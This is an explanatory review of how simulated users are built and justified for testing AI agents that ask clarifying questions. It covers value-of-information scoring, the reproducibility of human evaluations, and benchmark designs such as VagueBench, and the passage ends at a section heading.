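# Simulated users for evaluating AI agents that ask clarifying questions

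## Agents that ask questions, and the argument for simulating the person who answers

A clarification-seeking agent is an AI system that can ask its user for missing information before it answers or acts. Most such agents today are large language models connected to tools that let them search the web, query databases or edit files. People seldom tell an agent everything it needs, so it has to ask or guess. Testing how well it asks requires someone to answer, and researchers now often use a second language model, known as a simulated user. Researchers disagree about whether scores from such a test show how the agent would perform with real people.

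*Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database user who types "list the top earners". The request doesn't specify how many people to return or what counts as earnings. If the user might want five people or ten, and might mean base salary or salary plus bonuses, there are four interpretations, and each calls for a different database query. All four queries run without error and return a plausible list of names, but three of the lists are wrong for this user.

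A request like this is an underspecified task because it leaves out something the agent needs to work out what the user wants. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a query as underspecified when its words and the available context together do not settle which actions the user intends. Under this definition, if the agent can read a company handbook that defines "top earners" as the ten highest base salaries, the request is not underspecified, and a question would only waste the user's time.

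*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to underspecified requests into three kinds: asking, stating an assumption and going ahead, and showing no sign of having noticed that anything was missing. Stating the assumption lets the user catch a mistake afterwards, which is enough when the agent has produced a list of names but helps little when it has deleted a file. Language models seldom ask. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), they did so on fewer than 11% of underspecified queries.

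An agent that guesses wrong about what the user wants has failed, however well it does the work that follows. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of unclear instructions on 48 computer tasks, running each task with complete instructions and again with the goal, the context or the constraints left vague or missing. Unclear goals cut the rate of completed tasks by 57 percentage points. Some of that drop came from agents that rightly stopped to ask a question, because nobody replied and their tasks counted as unfinished. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points, which a user who checked only the finished product could easily miss.

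Evaluators can fairly mark an agent down for breaking a rule that nobody told it. The user has the rule in mind and bears the loss when it is broken, and the agent could have asked. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions agents did ask would have let them finish much of the work they left incomplete, but would not have prevented most of the constraint violations. This suggests that agents ask more readily when they are stuck than when they are about to break a constraint.

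Some questions are worth more than others. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement it brings to the best result the agent can expect to deliver:

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

Here h is the conversation so far, a the question, o the user's answer, y the result the agent delivers and U(y) its usefulness to the user. Suppose that the four readings of "list the top earners" are equally likely, and that the right list is worth 1 and any other list 0. If the agent guesses, its expected usefulness is 1/4. If it first asks how many people to return, two readings remain and the expected usefulness rises to 1/2, so the question is worth 1/4. Asking next whether bonuses count raises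 it to 1, so that question is worth 1/2. If the agent had asked about bonuses first, that question would have been worth 1/4 and the other 1/2, because a question's worth depends on what the conversation has already settled. The formula also leaves out the time and patience each question takes from the user, so a good agent must also decide when to stop asking.

### Why a fixed list of questions and answers fails

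Many benchmarks for language models pair a fixed input with a reference answer. That format cannot score an agent that asks questions, because the user's next message depends on what the agent asked. A test designer might write down "How many people should I include?" with the answer "ten". If the agent instead asks whether the user has a minimum salary in mind, the test has no reply, although a person would have answered at once. Comparing the agent's wording with the designer's does not help much either. "What length of list do you need?" seeks the same information as the designer's question but shares no words with it. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) accordingly treats text-matching scores as unreliable for models that write their own clarifying questions.

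Researchers in conversational search, where a search engine can ask what the user wants before showing results, met this problem early. Aliannejadi, Crestani and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, pointed out that a test without live users would need human answers to every question a system could ask, which nobody can collect. They settled for a large bank of questions and treated it as if it were complete. The resulting dataset, Qulac, has more than 10,000 question-answer pairs for 198 search topics. In one example, two users both type "dinosaur" but want different things, so the system asks both the same first question and must then respond differently to their answers.

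The bank grows quickly once conversations run beyond a single question. *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (2021) describes a successor dataset, ClariQ, whose 3,304 questions are chained into about 203,000 synthetic conversations of two turns and 1.39 million of three. Even then, a system can only ask questions from the list. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) observe in *An In-depth Investigation of User Response Simulation for Conversational Search* that a recorded dataset has nothing to score a system against once the system asks something new and steers the conversation elsewhere.

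Huang and colleagues avoid the difficulty by never answering the agent. When the agent asks for clarification, they replace its score for that run with the average score the same agent earned when it had complete instructions. This method needs no user, real or simulated, but it gives a poor question the same credit as a good one, because it treats any request for clarification as if the user had supplied all the missing information.

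### The parts of an interactive test

To score an agent's questions, a test has to let the agent ask them and get answers. The agent is the system under test. The user, a person or a program, answers the agent's questions and holds the hidden information, which the agent must find out by asking. A third component scores the outcome. If a program can check the final result, for instance by running a query and inspecting its output, that program is the verifier. If the result is prose, or the conversation itself is being graded, the scorer is often a judge, a language model that grades the dialogue or its result.

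For "list the top earners", the designer picks one of the four interpretations, say the ten people with the highest base salary, and gives it to the user. The agent sees the request and the layout of the database. It asks how many people to include, and the user replies "ten". It asks whether bonuses count, and the user says no. The agent then writes its query, and the verifier runs it and compares the rows with those of the intended query. If the designer had given the user a different interpretation, the user would have answered the same questions differently, and this query would have failed.

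*A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2025) uses a simulated user and a judge to evaluate how an agent clarifies questions about supply chains. The opening request might be "What is the forecast?", without the product, warehouse or month. The simulated user receives the complete question and a persona, which may be cooperative, vague or awkward. The agent asks questions until it considers the request clear, then writes out the full question as it understands it. The judge sees the transcript and the original complete question, and grades qualities including the relevance of the agent's questions and the accuracy of its final version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played all three roles in the experiment.

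### From hand-written rules to prompted language models

Simulated users are much older than language models. Gohsen, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2025), in *User Simulation in Practice*, trace simulation in the testing of search systems back to the 1960s. For spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services that book flights, some early simulators followed deterministic rules, which could not reproduce the variety of human behaviour. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a statistical alternative that estimates, from recorded dialogues, how likely each user action is after a given system action. Their simulated user remembered only the system's last turn. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques*, give an example in which such a user says it is flying from New York and, one turn later, gives New York as the destination.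 Later designs added an explicit goal. In the most influential, *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007), Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues gave the simulated user both a goal, such as finding a central bar that serves beer and getting its phone number, and an agenda, which is a stack of things still to say. If the system mistakenly offers a wine bar, the simulated user puts a correction on top of the stack and says it next. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes this design as a probabilistic framework that is often mislabelled as rule-based. The 2007 experiment trained a dialogue system on simulated conversations and then tested it with 40 people, who completed 145 of 160 dialogues successfully.

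Agenda-based simulated users suit tasks with a few known slots, such as area and price range, but work poorly for open questions. Clarification datasets such as Qulac and ClariQ provided examples of how people answer open questions. *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (Sekulić, Aliannejadi and Crestani, 2022) used these examples to train GPT-2, an early language model, to write an answer from a description of what the user is looking for. Within a year, *Exploiting Simulated User Feedback for Conversational Search* (2023) introduced ConvSim, a simulator that needed no such training and instead prompted the larger GPT-3 with a few examples. In 2025, three shared tasks, in which research groups compete on a common problem, covered user simulation for search and debating systems. Benchmarks for agents that use tools now commonly simulate users in the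 same way, by giving a language model a description of a person's situation and instructions for playing that person.

### The argument for substitution

Training an agent with a simulated user commits nobody to the view that the simulation is accurate, because a later test with people can expose what went wrong. Reporting a simulated score as the agent's result is a bolder step. The reasons for taking it lie scattered across the literature. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

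1. Tests with people are too slow, costly and variable to rerun for every new agent.
2. A test with a simulated user can be rerun with the same result.
3. The simulated user reveals, withholds and reacts as people do, wherever this affects the agent.
4. The scorer marks the dialogue as people would.

Therefore the simulated score can stand in for the human one.

Schatzmann and colleagues noted as early as 2006 that trials with people need many subjects and make each round of improvement slow. Bernard (2024), in *Leveraging User Simulation to Develop and Evaluate Conversational Information Access Agents*, adds that studies with people are hard to reproduce. These problems give researchers a reason to look for a substitute, but they don't show that any given substitute is accurate.

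Sekulić and colleagues describe the simulated user as scalable, cheap, fast and consistent. The consistency promised in the second premise involves two separate claims. The first is repeatability, which means that another team can run the experiment again with the same design. This is easy enough if the first team publishes its prompts and names its models. The argument also needs reproducibility, which means that the second run gives the same scores or conclusions.

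The premise about behaviour requires only that simulated users not differ from people in ways that change what the agent learns or does next. It doesn't matter if a simulated user never makes typing errors, as long as the agent reads clean and misspelt messages equally well. But if the agent asks "How many people?" and the simulated user answers "ten, by base salary, without bonuses", the difference matters because the agent has learned about earnings without having to ask.

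Even a faithful simulated user doesn't settle how to score the agent. A verifier that checks only the list of names gives the same score to an agent that asked two sensible questions and one that asked fifteen, though a person might have given up on the second agent long before it produced the list. A simulated user that also grades the agent can imitate a person well and still grade badly. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) gives the example of a simulated user that sounds natural but approves broken work.

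The conclusion can also be read strictly or weakly. On the strict reading, an agent that scores 70% in simulation would score about 70% with people. On the weaker reading, the better of two agents in simulation would also be the better one with people. If a simulated user raised every agent's score by ten points, the strict reading would be false but the weaker one would still be true. The weaker reading may be all that a developer choosing between two versions needs.

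Evidence for one of these premises is not evidence for the others. The premises about repetition and behaviour can even conflict, because people vary, and a simulated user that varied as they do would give somewhat different scores from one small run to the next. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) objects that agent benchmarks have widely adopted simulated users without checking them against real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) says simulators are useful for fast, repeatable experiments, but argues that success with one shows only that the agent can handle that simulator.

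Suppose that a program plays the user in the top-earners test and answers every question with the same sentence, "The ten people with the highest base salary." An agent that asks "Anything else?" learns what it needs, writes the right query and passes. Because the program, the agent and the verifier are all deterministic, the agent will pass on every rerun, but its perfect score won't measure whether it can find the right question to ask a person.

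## Why evaluations with people are slow and hard to repeat

Advocates of simulated users argue that tests with people are too slow, costly and variable to rerun for every new agent. Most of the evidence comes from natural language processing (NLP), where researchers routinely pay people to rate summaries, translations or chatbots. NLP researchers treat these human evaluations as their most trustworthy test of quality, but until recently hardly anyone checked whether repeating them produces the same results.

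Whether another team can repeat an evaluation with people depends largely on whether the original team recorded which outputs participants saw, what question they answered and how many took part. The evaluation is reproducible if the second team then gets the same scores or conclusions.

NLP papers more often report how well the raters within one study agreed with each other than whether a rerun gave similar results. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) points out that the first is weak evidence of the second. Five colleagues in one lab might agree almost perfectly when rating a hundred clarifying questions because they decided beforehand what counts as a good question. Five people in another lab could agree just as well among themselves and still rank the agents in the opposite order. Conversely, enough raters can produce stable averages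 even if they disagree about individual items.

### Missing records and flawed experiments

ReproHum, a UK-funded project, set out to rerun published human evaluations and learn what makes them reproducible. Belz and colleagues searched two leading NLP venues for papers from 2018 to 2022 that contained the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants", and found 177. They excluded papers that reported no new human evaluation and a few that were impractical to rerun, which left 116. Only about 5% of these had enough publicly available detail to attempt a rerun, and a fresh random sample of 20 papers gave the same figure. For 12 of the 26 experiments in those 20 papers, the team could not establish how many people had taken part.

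For *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues asked for details of the human evaluations in 116 papers. Even after reminders, they received replies for only 39% of the papers. Many of those who replied could not help, most often because they had left the post they held at the time, usually as graduate students, and nobody had kept the files. Twenty authors supplied enough information for the team to continue. The team estimates that about 20% of human evaluations are repeatable with the authors' help, though after several more rounds of questions it had every detail it wanted for only 15 papers, or 13%.

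Most of these evaluations were cheap enough to repeat, but nobody could say exactly what repeating them would involve. The team dropped only six papers because paying the evaluators again would have cost more than $2,000.

Complete records brought a different problem to light. The team picked six experiments to rerun first, and found flaws in five of them. Across the set, the flaws included these:

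- Published figures made some systems look better or worse than the ratings warranted.
- A programming mistake left items in a fixed order when the researchers had meant to shuffle them.
- Researchers ran improvised attention checks on some participants and not others. They barred those who failed from further work, kept the ratings those people had already given, and could not say afterwards what the checks had been.
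- Where ratings conflicted, researchers took those of a preferred participant instead of an average.

An exact rerun would repeat such mistakes, and correcting them would make it a different experiment. The team therefore abandoned its original design and decided to standardise and correct each experiment, then have two labs run the corrected version and compare their results.

### Putting a number on the difference

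If two runs of an evaluation give a system different scores, someone has to decide how much difference is too much. Researchers used to make that call case by case, which left their verdicts impossible to compare. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, proposes a common measure borrowed from the science of measurement, the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. Reruns are rare, so there are usually only two to four scores to work with, and the measure needs correcting for small samples. The corrected version is called CV*:

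$$\mathrm{CV}^* = 100\left(1+\frac{1}{4n}\right)\frac{s^*}{|m|}, \qquad s^* = \frac{s}{c_4(n)}$$

Here n is the number of runs, m is the mean of their scores and s is the sample standard deviation. A standard deviation calculated from only a few values tends to be too low, and dividing by c₄(n) corrects for this. For two runs, c₄ is about 0.798.

In one experiment, five people rated the readability of questions and answers that an AI system had written for children's stories, on a scale from 1 to 5. The system's mean rating was 4.71 in the original study and 3.85 when a lab at the University of Twente repeated the experiment. Because the scale starts at 1, the calculation subtracts 1 from each score, giving 3.71 and 2.85. Their mean is 3.28 and their standard deviation is 0.608, which the correction raises to 0.762. Multiplying by 1.125 and dividing by 3.28 gives 0.2614, or a CV* of 26.14.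 Without the subtraction, the same ratings would have given a CV* of about 20, only because the scale starts at 1 instead of 0. With two runs, CV* is approximately the gap between the shifted scores as a percentage of their mean.

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, count a CV* of up to about 10 as good for a human evaluation, 10 to 30 as medium and anything higher as poor. By that standard, the story experiment did only moderately well. But CV* is calculated for one system at a time, and researchers usually want to know which system is better. To measure that, the organisers count how many pairs of systems come out in the same order in both runs. The three sources of questions compared in the story experiment all scored lower in the rerun, but every pair kept its order.

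Here one group of people stood in for another and produced the same order but different scores, which meets the weaker test of substitution but not the strict one. It would be unreasonable to expect a simulated user to match human scores more closely than a second group of people does.

### The eight reruns of 2025

ReproNLP is a shared task in which labs rerun earlier evaluations and compare the results. Its 2025 edition received eight reruns of six experiments, all from ReproHum's partner labs.

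| What people judged | Evaluators in the original | Mean CV* | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries written in another language | 7 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning | unknown | 4.11 (three runs) | 6 of 6 in both reruns |
| Readability of questions and answers for children's stories | 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept the meaning | 6 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
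| Overall quality of summaries made of extracted sentences | 4 | 33.89 (three runs) | 1 of 1 in one rerun, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |

(A CV* from three runs is not directly comparable with one from two.)

In the most successful case, seven people picked the best and the worst of four summaries. The reference summaries scored 0.26 in the original and 0.25 in the rerun, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the other scores changed just as little. Belz and colleagues had not found a lower CV*, a measure of how much scores vary between runs, for any human evaluation in the series.

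The experiment on rewritten sentences went very differently. Six people rated from 0 to 100 how well each new sentence preserved the meaning of the old one. The system that came first in the original study, with 90, came last in the rerun, with 46. Only 6 of the 15 pairs of systems kept their order, fewer than the seven or eight that random shuffling would preserve on average. For the scientific definitions, the original study found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' output, counting an error only when both evaluators saw one. In the rerun, the rates were nearly equal, at 57%, 51% and 54%.

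The organisers pooled these results with those of 2023 and 2024, giving 26 experiments in all. In 13 of the 14 experiments with seven or more evaluators, CV* stayed below 23. It averaged 16.35 when people compared outputs and 23.06 when they rated each output separately. Most of the best results came from experiments that offered three answers or fewer. The worst, a CV* of nearly 150, came from asking two people to count redundancies in a text. These are only associations, and the experiments were few and differed in many other ways. Still, they are discouraging for anyone testing agents that ask questions, because deciding whether a question was worth the user's time, given everything said before it, is closer to the demanding judgements that reproduced badly than to picking the better of two sentences.

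### Asking language models to settle a conflict

When an evaluation and its rerun contradict each other, it is unclear which one to believe. In 2025 the ReproNLP organisers had language models repeat the evaluation, which is cheaper than a third run with more people. They relied on *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025). When two human runs conflicted, the models' ratings tended to match one of them closely and the other hardly at all.

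For each item, the organisers used as many different models as there had been human raters, gave them nearly the same instructions and combined their answers in the same way. Where they couldn't extract an answer from a model's output, they filled in a random one. On the scientific definitions, the models ordered all three pairs of systems as the original study had, but only one pair as the rerun had. Belz and colleagues conclude that the original study's results are probably closer to the truth.

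The other two conflicts show the limits of such a check. In the experiment on extracted summaries, the models' ranking agreed with the original and one rerun but not with the other rerun. However, the experiment had only two systems, so a random ranking would have matched the original half the time, and the models' average ranks for the two were nearly equal, at 1.33 and 1.35. On the rewritten sentences, the models matched the original's order for 10 of 15 pairs and the rerun's for 9, but their scores were closer to the rerun's, so that conflict remains unresolved.

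The organisers stress that even when one rerun clearly disagrees with the others, it may have been done carefully and simply drawn an unusual group of people. Using language models as raters is also circular, because researchers decide whether to trust a model by comparing its ratings with human ones. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) found across 20 evaluation tasks that models' agreement with people varied from task to task, and they advise checking a model against human ratings before relying on it. Huidrom and Belz point out that this check brings back the cost that automatic evaluation was supposed to avoid. The check also has no reliable standard to use when the human ratings are themselves in dispute.

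### What conversation adds

Participants in the ReproNLP experiments judged existing texts, so a second group could judge the same ones. A test of an agent that asks clarifying questions has no such fixed material, because the agent's next message depends on the user's reply. When the agent asks how many top earners to include, one person might say "ten", another might say "just the main ones", and a third might ask what is usual. After a few turns, the three people are rating different conversations.

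*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated users with real ones, using 909 conversations that 107 hired crowd workers held with nine language models. Some workers were tutored through a mathematics problem and others got help writing a document, such as an email or a blog post. Afterwards they rated the assistant from 1 to 10. A conversation took more than 20 minutes and cost on average $5.33 for tutoring and $6.50 for documents, although the paper elsewhere gives the payment for a tutoring task as $7.50. The team also ran several pilot studies, released the work in batches and screened each batch for careless submissions.

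At those rates, testing one new version of an agent in 100 conversations takes over 33 hours of people's time and costs roughly $500 to $750. Many teams could afford that once, but a team that produces ten versions a week would need more than 330 hours of conversation in that time, and would wait for results with each version. A simulated conversation cost Dou and colleagues about ten cents.

The workers chose their own topics and got an assistant at random, so sometimes two of them worked on the same topic with the same assistant. This happened for 186 pairs of people writing documents. In 78.5% of those pairs, the two people gave the assistant different ratings, but in only 41.9% did the ratings differ by more than one point. Tutoring produced only 34 such pairs, of which 85.3% gave different ratings and 55.9% differed by more than one point. In 35.3% of the tutoring pairs, one person reached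 the right answer and the other did not. These differences come partly from how the conversations went and partly from how strictly people mark or how much mathematics they know, but the figures don't show how much each contributes.

Dou and colleagues note that ratings from different rounds of testing are not directly comparable, because it is hard to bring back the same people. Suppose workers in spring give one agent an average of 7.8, and different workers in autumn give its successor 8.1. The successor may be better, or the autumn group may be more generous. It is safer to retest the old agent alongside the new one, but this doubles the cost. A public ranking of twenty agents would need all twenty retested whenever a new one was added.

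The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) also cites evidence that rewording a question to raters can change how easily a study detects a difference between systems. It adds that trained experts usually agree with each other more than crowd workers do, but are harder to recruit.

Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) showed in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* that live conversations with people can still give stable results. Chatbot competitions had tried live human evaluation before, and at least one had discarded the results because so many conversations were senseless, offensive or contrary to the instructions. Ji and colleagues had crowd workers chat with ten chatbots about any topic they liked and then rate each conversation on seven statements, such as whether it was fun. When they repeated the whole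 experiment, the chatbots' scores in the two runs correlated at 0.969, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Two features of the design made this possible. First, each worker also talked, without knowing it, to a sabotaged chatbot that gave random and garbled replies. The researchers discarded data from workers whose ratings did not clearly separate this chatbot from the others, which removed 30% of the workers in the first run and 44% in the second. Second, the researchers adjusted for harsh and lenient workers by expressing each rating relative to that worker's own average and spread. Individual ratings were still noisy, but the noise averaged out over enough conversations.

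"Enough" meant about 250 workers and 1,500 conversations per run, with each conversation lasting about seven minutes. If the conversations were as long and expensive as SimulatorArena's, a run of that size would take at least 500 hours and cost $8,000 or more. The same team conducted both runs on the same crowdsourcing platform, so we don't know whether another lab would get the same result. Casual chat is also an easier case than clarification, because the chatbot doesn't have to find out anything in particular from its user. Still, the experiment shows that results can be stable even when people steer conversations in their own way.

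### How much better practice could fix

Much of this poor record reflects careless research, and researchers can become more careful. Reiter (2024), in *Common flaws in NLP evaluation experiments*, blames a research culture that puts too little weight on running and reporting experiments properly. He thinks changing it will be hard but possible, and suggests that journals start by changing how they review papers. Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, offer a more technical remedy. Researchers would define every step before the experiment begins, from choosing the items to running the statistics, and write as much of it as possible as a program. They could test the program on made-up responses before paying anyone. Thomson and Belz examined 20 papers whose authors had shared materials. Six of the studies had excluded some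 participants' responses without recording how. If a program had excluded them, its code would have recorded the method.

Such measures take little effort and would make far more experiments repeatable, but they would do less for reproducibility. The researchers behind the original experiments in ReproNLP 2025 had given the organisers very detailed information, and the organisers settled any remaining unclear points with the labs. These were among the best-documented human evaluations in the field, yet when one of them was repeated, only 6 of 15 pairs kept their original order. Small differences in procedure may have contributed, since the organisers had stopped trying to eliminate every one, reasoning that a sound evaluation should give similar results despite minor changes.

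The changes that do seem to improve reproducibility have drawbacks. Hiring more evaluators costs more money. Simpler judgements are cheaper, but a choice between two outputs may not reveal whether a user found the fourth clarifying question irritating. The variability of human tests is therefore partly a problem of expense. That expense is a serious obstacle for a developer who wants to test every version of an agent, so the first premise of the argument for simulated users holds in that case. The premise is much weaker for a company about to release a finished agent to thousands of customers, which could pay for one large, well-run test with people and has good reason to.

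Some of the disagreement should be kept. Dou and colleagues take the differences between their paired workers as a sign of how varied users' experiences are. If a tutor leads one adult to the right answer and leaves another stuck, both outcomes are accurate measurements of the tutor. An average rating of 7 may mean that everyone was fairly satisfied, or that half the users gave it a 10 and the other half a 4, and a developer would respond differently in each case.

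CV* counts any gap between two runs as imprecision, so it cannot separate lasting differences among users from chance. If a fifth of the people who use a database agent answer its questions vaguely, about a fifth of any large sample should do so too, and a rerun with new participants should show a similar share. A small sample may contain several such people or none, which is one way that two careful studies of the same agent can reach different results. Recruiting more people brings the results closer together while still including vague users. Replacing the people with a simulated user that always answers clearly would also make the results agree, but the test would no longer show how the agent copes with users who don't.

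## How a simulated user is built

The designer of a simulated user has to decide before the test begins what the user will mention when answering an agent's questions, how much it will explain and when it will give up. A real person makes these decisions during the conversation. The designer's choices affect which agents score well.

### The parts

Every simulated user needs hidden information and a disclosure rule, which sets how much of that information the user reveals and when. Most designs also include a persona or writing style, and a stopping rule that ends the conversation. A few give the user its own tools, such as a phone whose settings it can change.

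Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, treat the user's next message as a random draw from a model:

$$u_{t+1} \sim U(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t, z)$$

Here h is the conversation so far, a the agent's latest message and z the hidden information. Adding a term s for persona and style gives a form that covers most current benchmarks:

$$u_{t+1} \sim U(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t, z, s)$$

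Suppose z is "the ten people with the highest base salary" and s is "brief and a little impatient". When the agent asks how many people to include, U might produce "ten" on most runs and "10, thanks" on others. A scripted user is the special case in which only one reply is possible. The disclosure rule is part of U, so two benchmarks that use the same z and s can still get different behaviour. For example, one user will say only "ten", while the other adds that bonuses don't count.

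A persona can be a single line or a whole biography. For *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote profiles for 56 users with more than 2,000 preferences between them, such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition. Some preferences change between tasks, so an agent that relies on what it learned last time may place the wrong order. Other designers take their profiles from real conversations.

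The stopping rule can change whether asking a clarifying question is worthwhile. In many tests, the conversation ends as soon as the agent gives an answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also tried a version in which the user could correct the answer instead of ending the conversation. Asking first then often gained nothing over answering at once and taking the correction. An agent that seldom asks can therefore look reckless when its first answer ends the conversation, but efficient when the user can correct it.

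### Why the agent must know less than the user

The simulated user must have information that the agent can't see. Otherwise the agent would have no reason to ask questions, and the test would measure only how well it does the task. Designers withhold this information either by deleting details from a complete request or by writing a brief that only the simulated user sees. Both methods give them an exact record of what is missing, so they can check whether the agent found it out.

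The simulated user shouldn't know everything either. Someone who wants the ten highest base salaries usually can't write the database query that finds them. Ghoroghchian and colleagues therefore divide each task record by who may read it. The agent gets the request and a description of the database, the simulated user gets a list of the ambiguities with their answers, and only the verifier needs the reference query. A simulated user that can read the reference query may leak parts of it to the agent.

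A simulated user also has to need the agent's help. A customer whose phone has lost its connection calls support because they don't know how to fix it. If a simulated customer fixed the phone unaided, the agent would have nothing to do. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference in ability between user and agent a "complexity asymmetry" and preserves it by limiting what its simulated customers can do.

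Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent decides whether to ask a question by simulating the answers it might get. They gave it a different user model from the one that plays the user in the test, because with the same model it could predict the test's user better than it could ever predict a person.

### Revealing the whole goal at once

The most tightly controlled design barely simulates a user. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) adapted two existing tests and made half of the tasks underspecified. The tests were WebShop, in which an agent shops online, and ALFWorld, in which it does household chores in a text-based simulation. The underspecified shopping tasks omit words such as "black" or "leather" but keep the type of product and the price limit. The underspecified household tasks omit either the object or its destination, as in "put a mug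 somewhere".

The agent chooses an action called "request clarification" rather than writing a question. If the task is underspecified, the environment reveals the full original goal and the task continues. Because Matsnev knows which tasks he altered, he can score the decision to ask as a yes-or-no classification, without using a language model to play the user or judge the conversation.

The agent's prompt tells it to rate how incomplete the request is from 0 to 1 and to ask a question if the rating reaches 0.5. GPT-5.1 asked on 48% of the underspecified household tasks, and 94% of its questions were justified. On the shopping tasks, it asked in only about 11% of the underspecified cases, and most of its questions came on tasks that were already fully specified. Part of the difference may be that a request for a shirt under a certain price sounds complete even without a colour. That can't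 explain all of it, because another model, GLM-4.7, asked on 83% of the underspecified shopping tasks.

This design cleanly measures whether an agent notices that something is missing but, like Huang and colleagues' scoring method, can't measure whether the agent knows what to ask.

### VagueBench, and a user that answers only what the agent asks

An evaluation that grades an agent's clarifying questions needs a simulated user that reveals some information and withholds the rest. In VagueBench, the simulated user follows written rules about what to reveal. Zhang and colleagues used this benchmark to find that models ask clarifying questions on fewer than 11% of underspecified queries.

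Zhang and colleagues started with more than 100,000 queries that people had typed into a commercial AI assistant. They kept the 4,930 that were complete enough to answer without further questions. Language models then listed each query's intents (what the person wants done) and details (how they want it done). The average query has 1.36 intents and 4.63 details.

A language model wrote two vaguer versions of each complete query. For example, one complete query is a request to summarise an article in five bullet points with a focus on its economic implications. The "intent-vague" version keeps the bullet points and the focus but replaces "summarize" with "work on", so the task is unclear. The "fully vague" version is "Help me work on this article". On average, the intent-vague versions keep 77% of the original information and the fully vague ones keep 19%.

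Another model, GLM-5.1, plays the user. Its instructions contain the complete need, the vague query that the agent will see, and a table of hidden items, each with trigger words and a ready-made reply. In one case the agent sees only "Palo Alto Japanese food". The user wants a restaurant recommendation near University Avenue for a business dinner, at around $120 per person and preferably with a private room. Five rules govern what the user says:

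1. If a question matches a hidden item in meaning, the user releases that item in a short reply. "Roughly how much do you want to spend?" gets the budget, whatever the exact wording.
2. If a question matches nothing, the user gives a stock reply chosen at random, such as "you decide for me".
3. The user never volunteers anything. "Any requirements for your meal?" may match only the occasion, in which case the user mentions the business dinner and leaves out the private room.
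4. The user releases each item once. If the agent asks again, the user repeats the answer or says it has already mentioned it, and the agent gets no further credit.
5. If one question matches several items, the user releases all of them in the same reply.

The conversation ends when the agent answers, when it has found every hidden item, or after ten turns. The second condition makes the test a little easier, because it stops agents that would otherwise have gone on to ask pointless questions.

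#### The three measures

The first measure is how often the model asks instead of answering. A language model classifies the agent's first reply, and a full answer with a polite follow-up question at the end counts as an answer. For N queries,

$$\text{Ask\%} = 100 \times \frac{N_{\text{ask}}}{N}$$

The information acquisition rate (IAR) measures how much the agent finds out per turn. With I for the hidden intents it recovered, D for the hidden details and T for the number of turns it spent asking,

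$$\text{IAR} = \frac{|I| + |D|}{\max(T, 1)}$$

Coverage F1 compares the agent's final answer with the user's complete need. Precision P falls when the answer contains assumptions that the user never made, and recall R falls when it leaves out something the user wanted:

$$\text{Cov. F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

#### One conversation, turn by turn

In one of the published conversations, the agent is a version of Qwen3.5-27B that Zhang and colleagues trained to ask questions. The query, "Short-term stocks for next Monday", gives the time, the strategy and the type of asset, but not what the user wants done.

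The agent first asks whether the user wants recommendations or a technical analysis of a particular sector or stock. The question matches the hidden intent, so the user asks for recommendations, either popular sectors or specific stocks. The agent next asks how much risk the user will accept, and the user replies that an aggressive approach is fine. On the third turn, the agent asks whether the user is an individual investor, because large institutions need to be able to trade in greater volume, and the user says yes.

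The agent then answers, suggesting leading companies in currently popular sectors. It advises watching where money flows when the market opens and setting a price at which to sell if the shares fall. It declines to name individual stocks, citing compliance rules.

If each reply revealed one hidden item, the agent recovered three items in three turns, for an IAR of 1. The complete need has six items, including the three already in the query. An answer that reflected all six and added one assumption would have a precision of 6/7, a recall of 1 and a coverage F1 of 0.92. If the agent had instead answered immediately, using the three stated items and guessing two others wrongly, its precision would be 3/5, its recall 3/6 and its coverage F1 0.55. Neither score measures whether the investment advice is sound.

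#### What the models did

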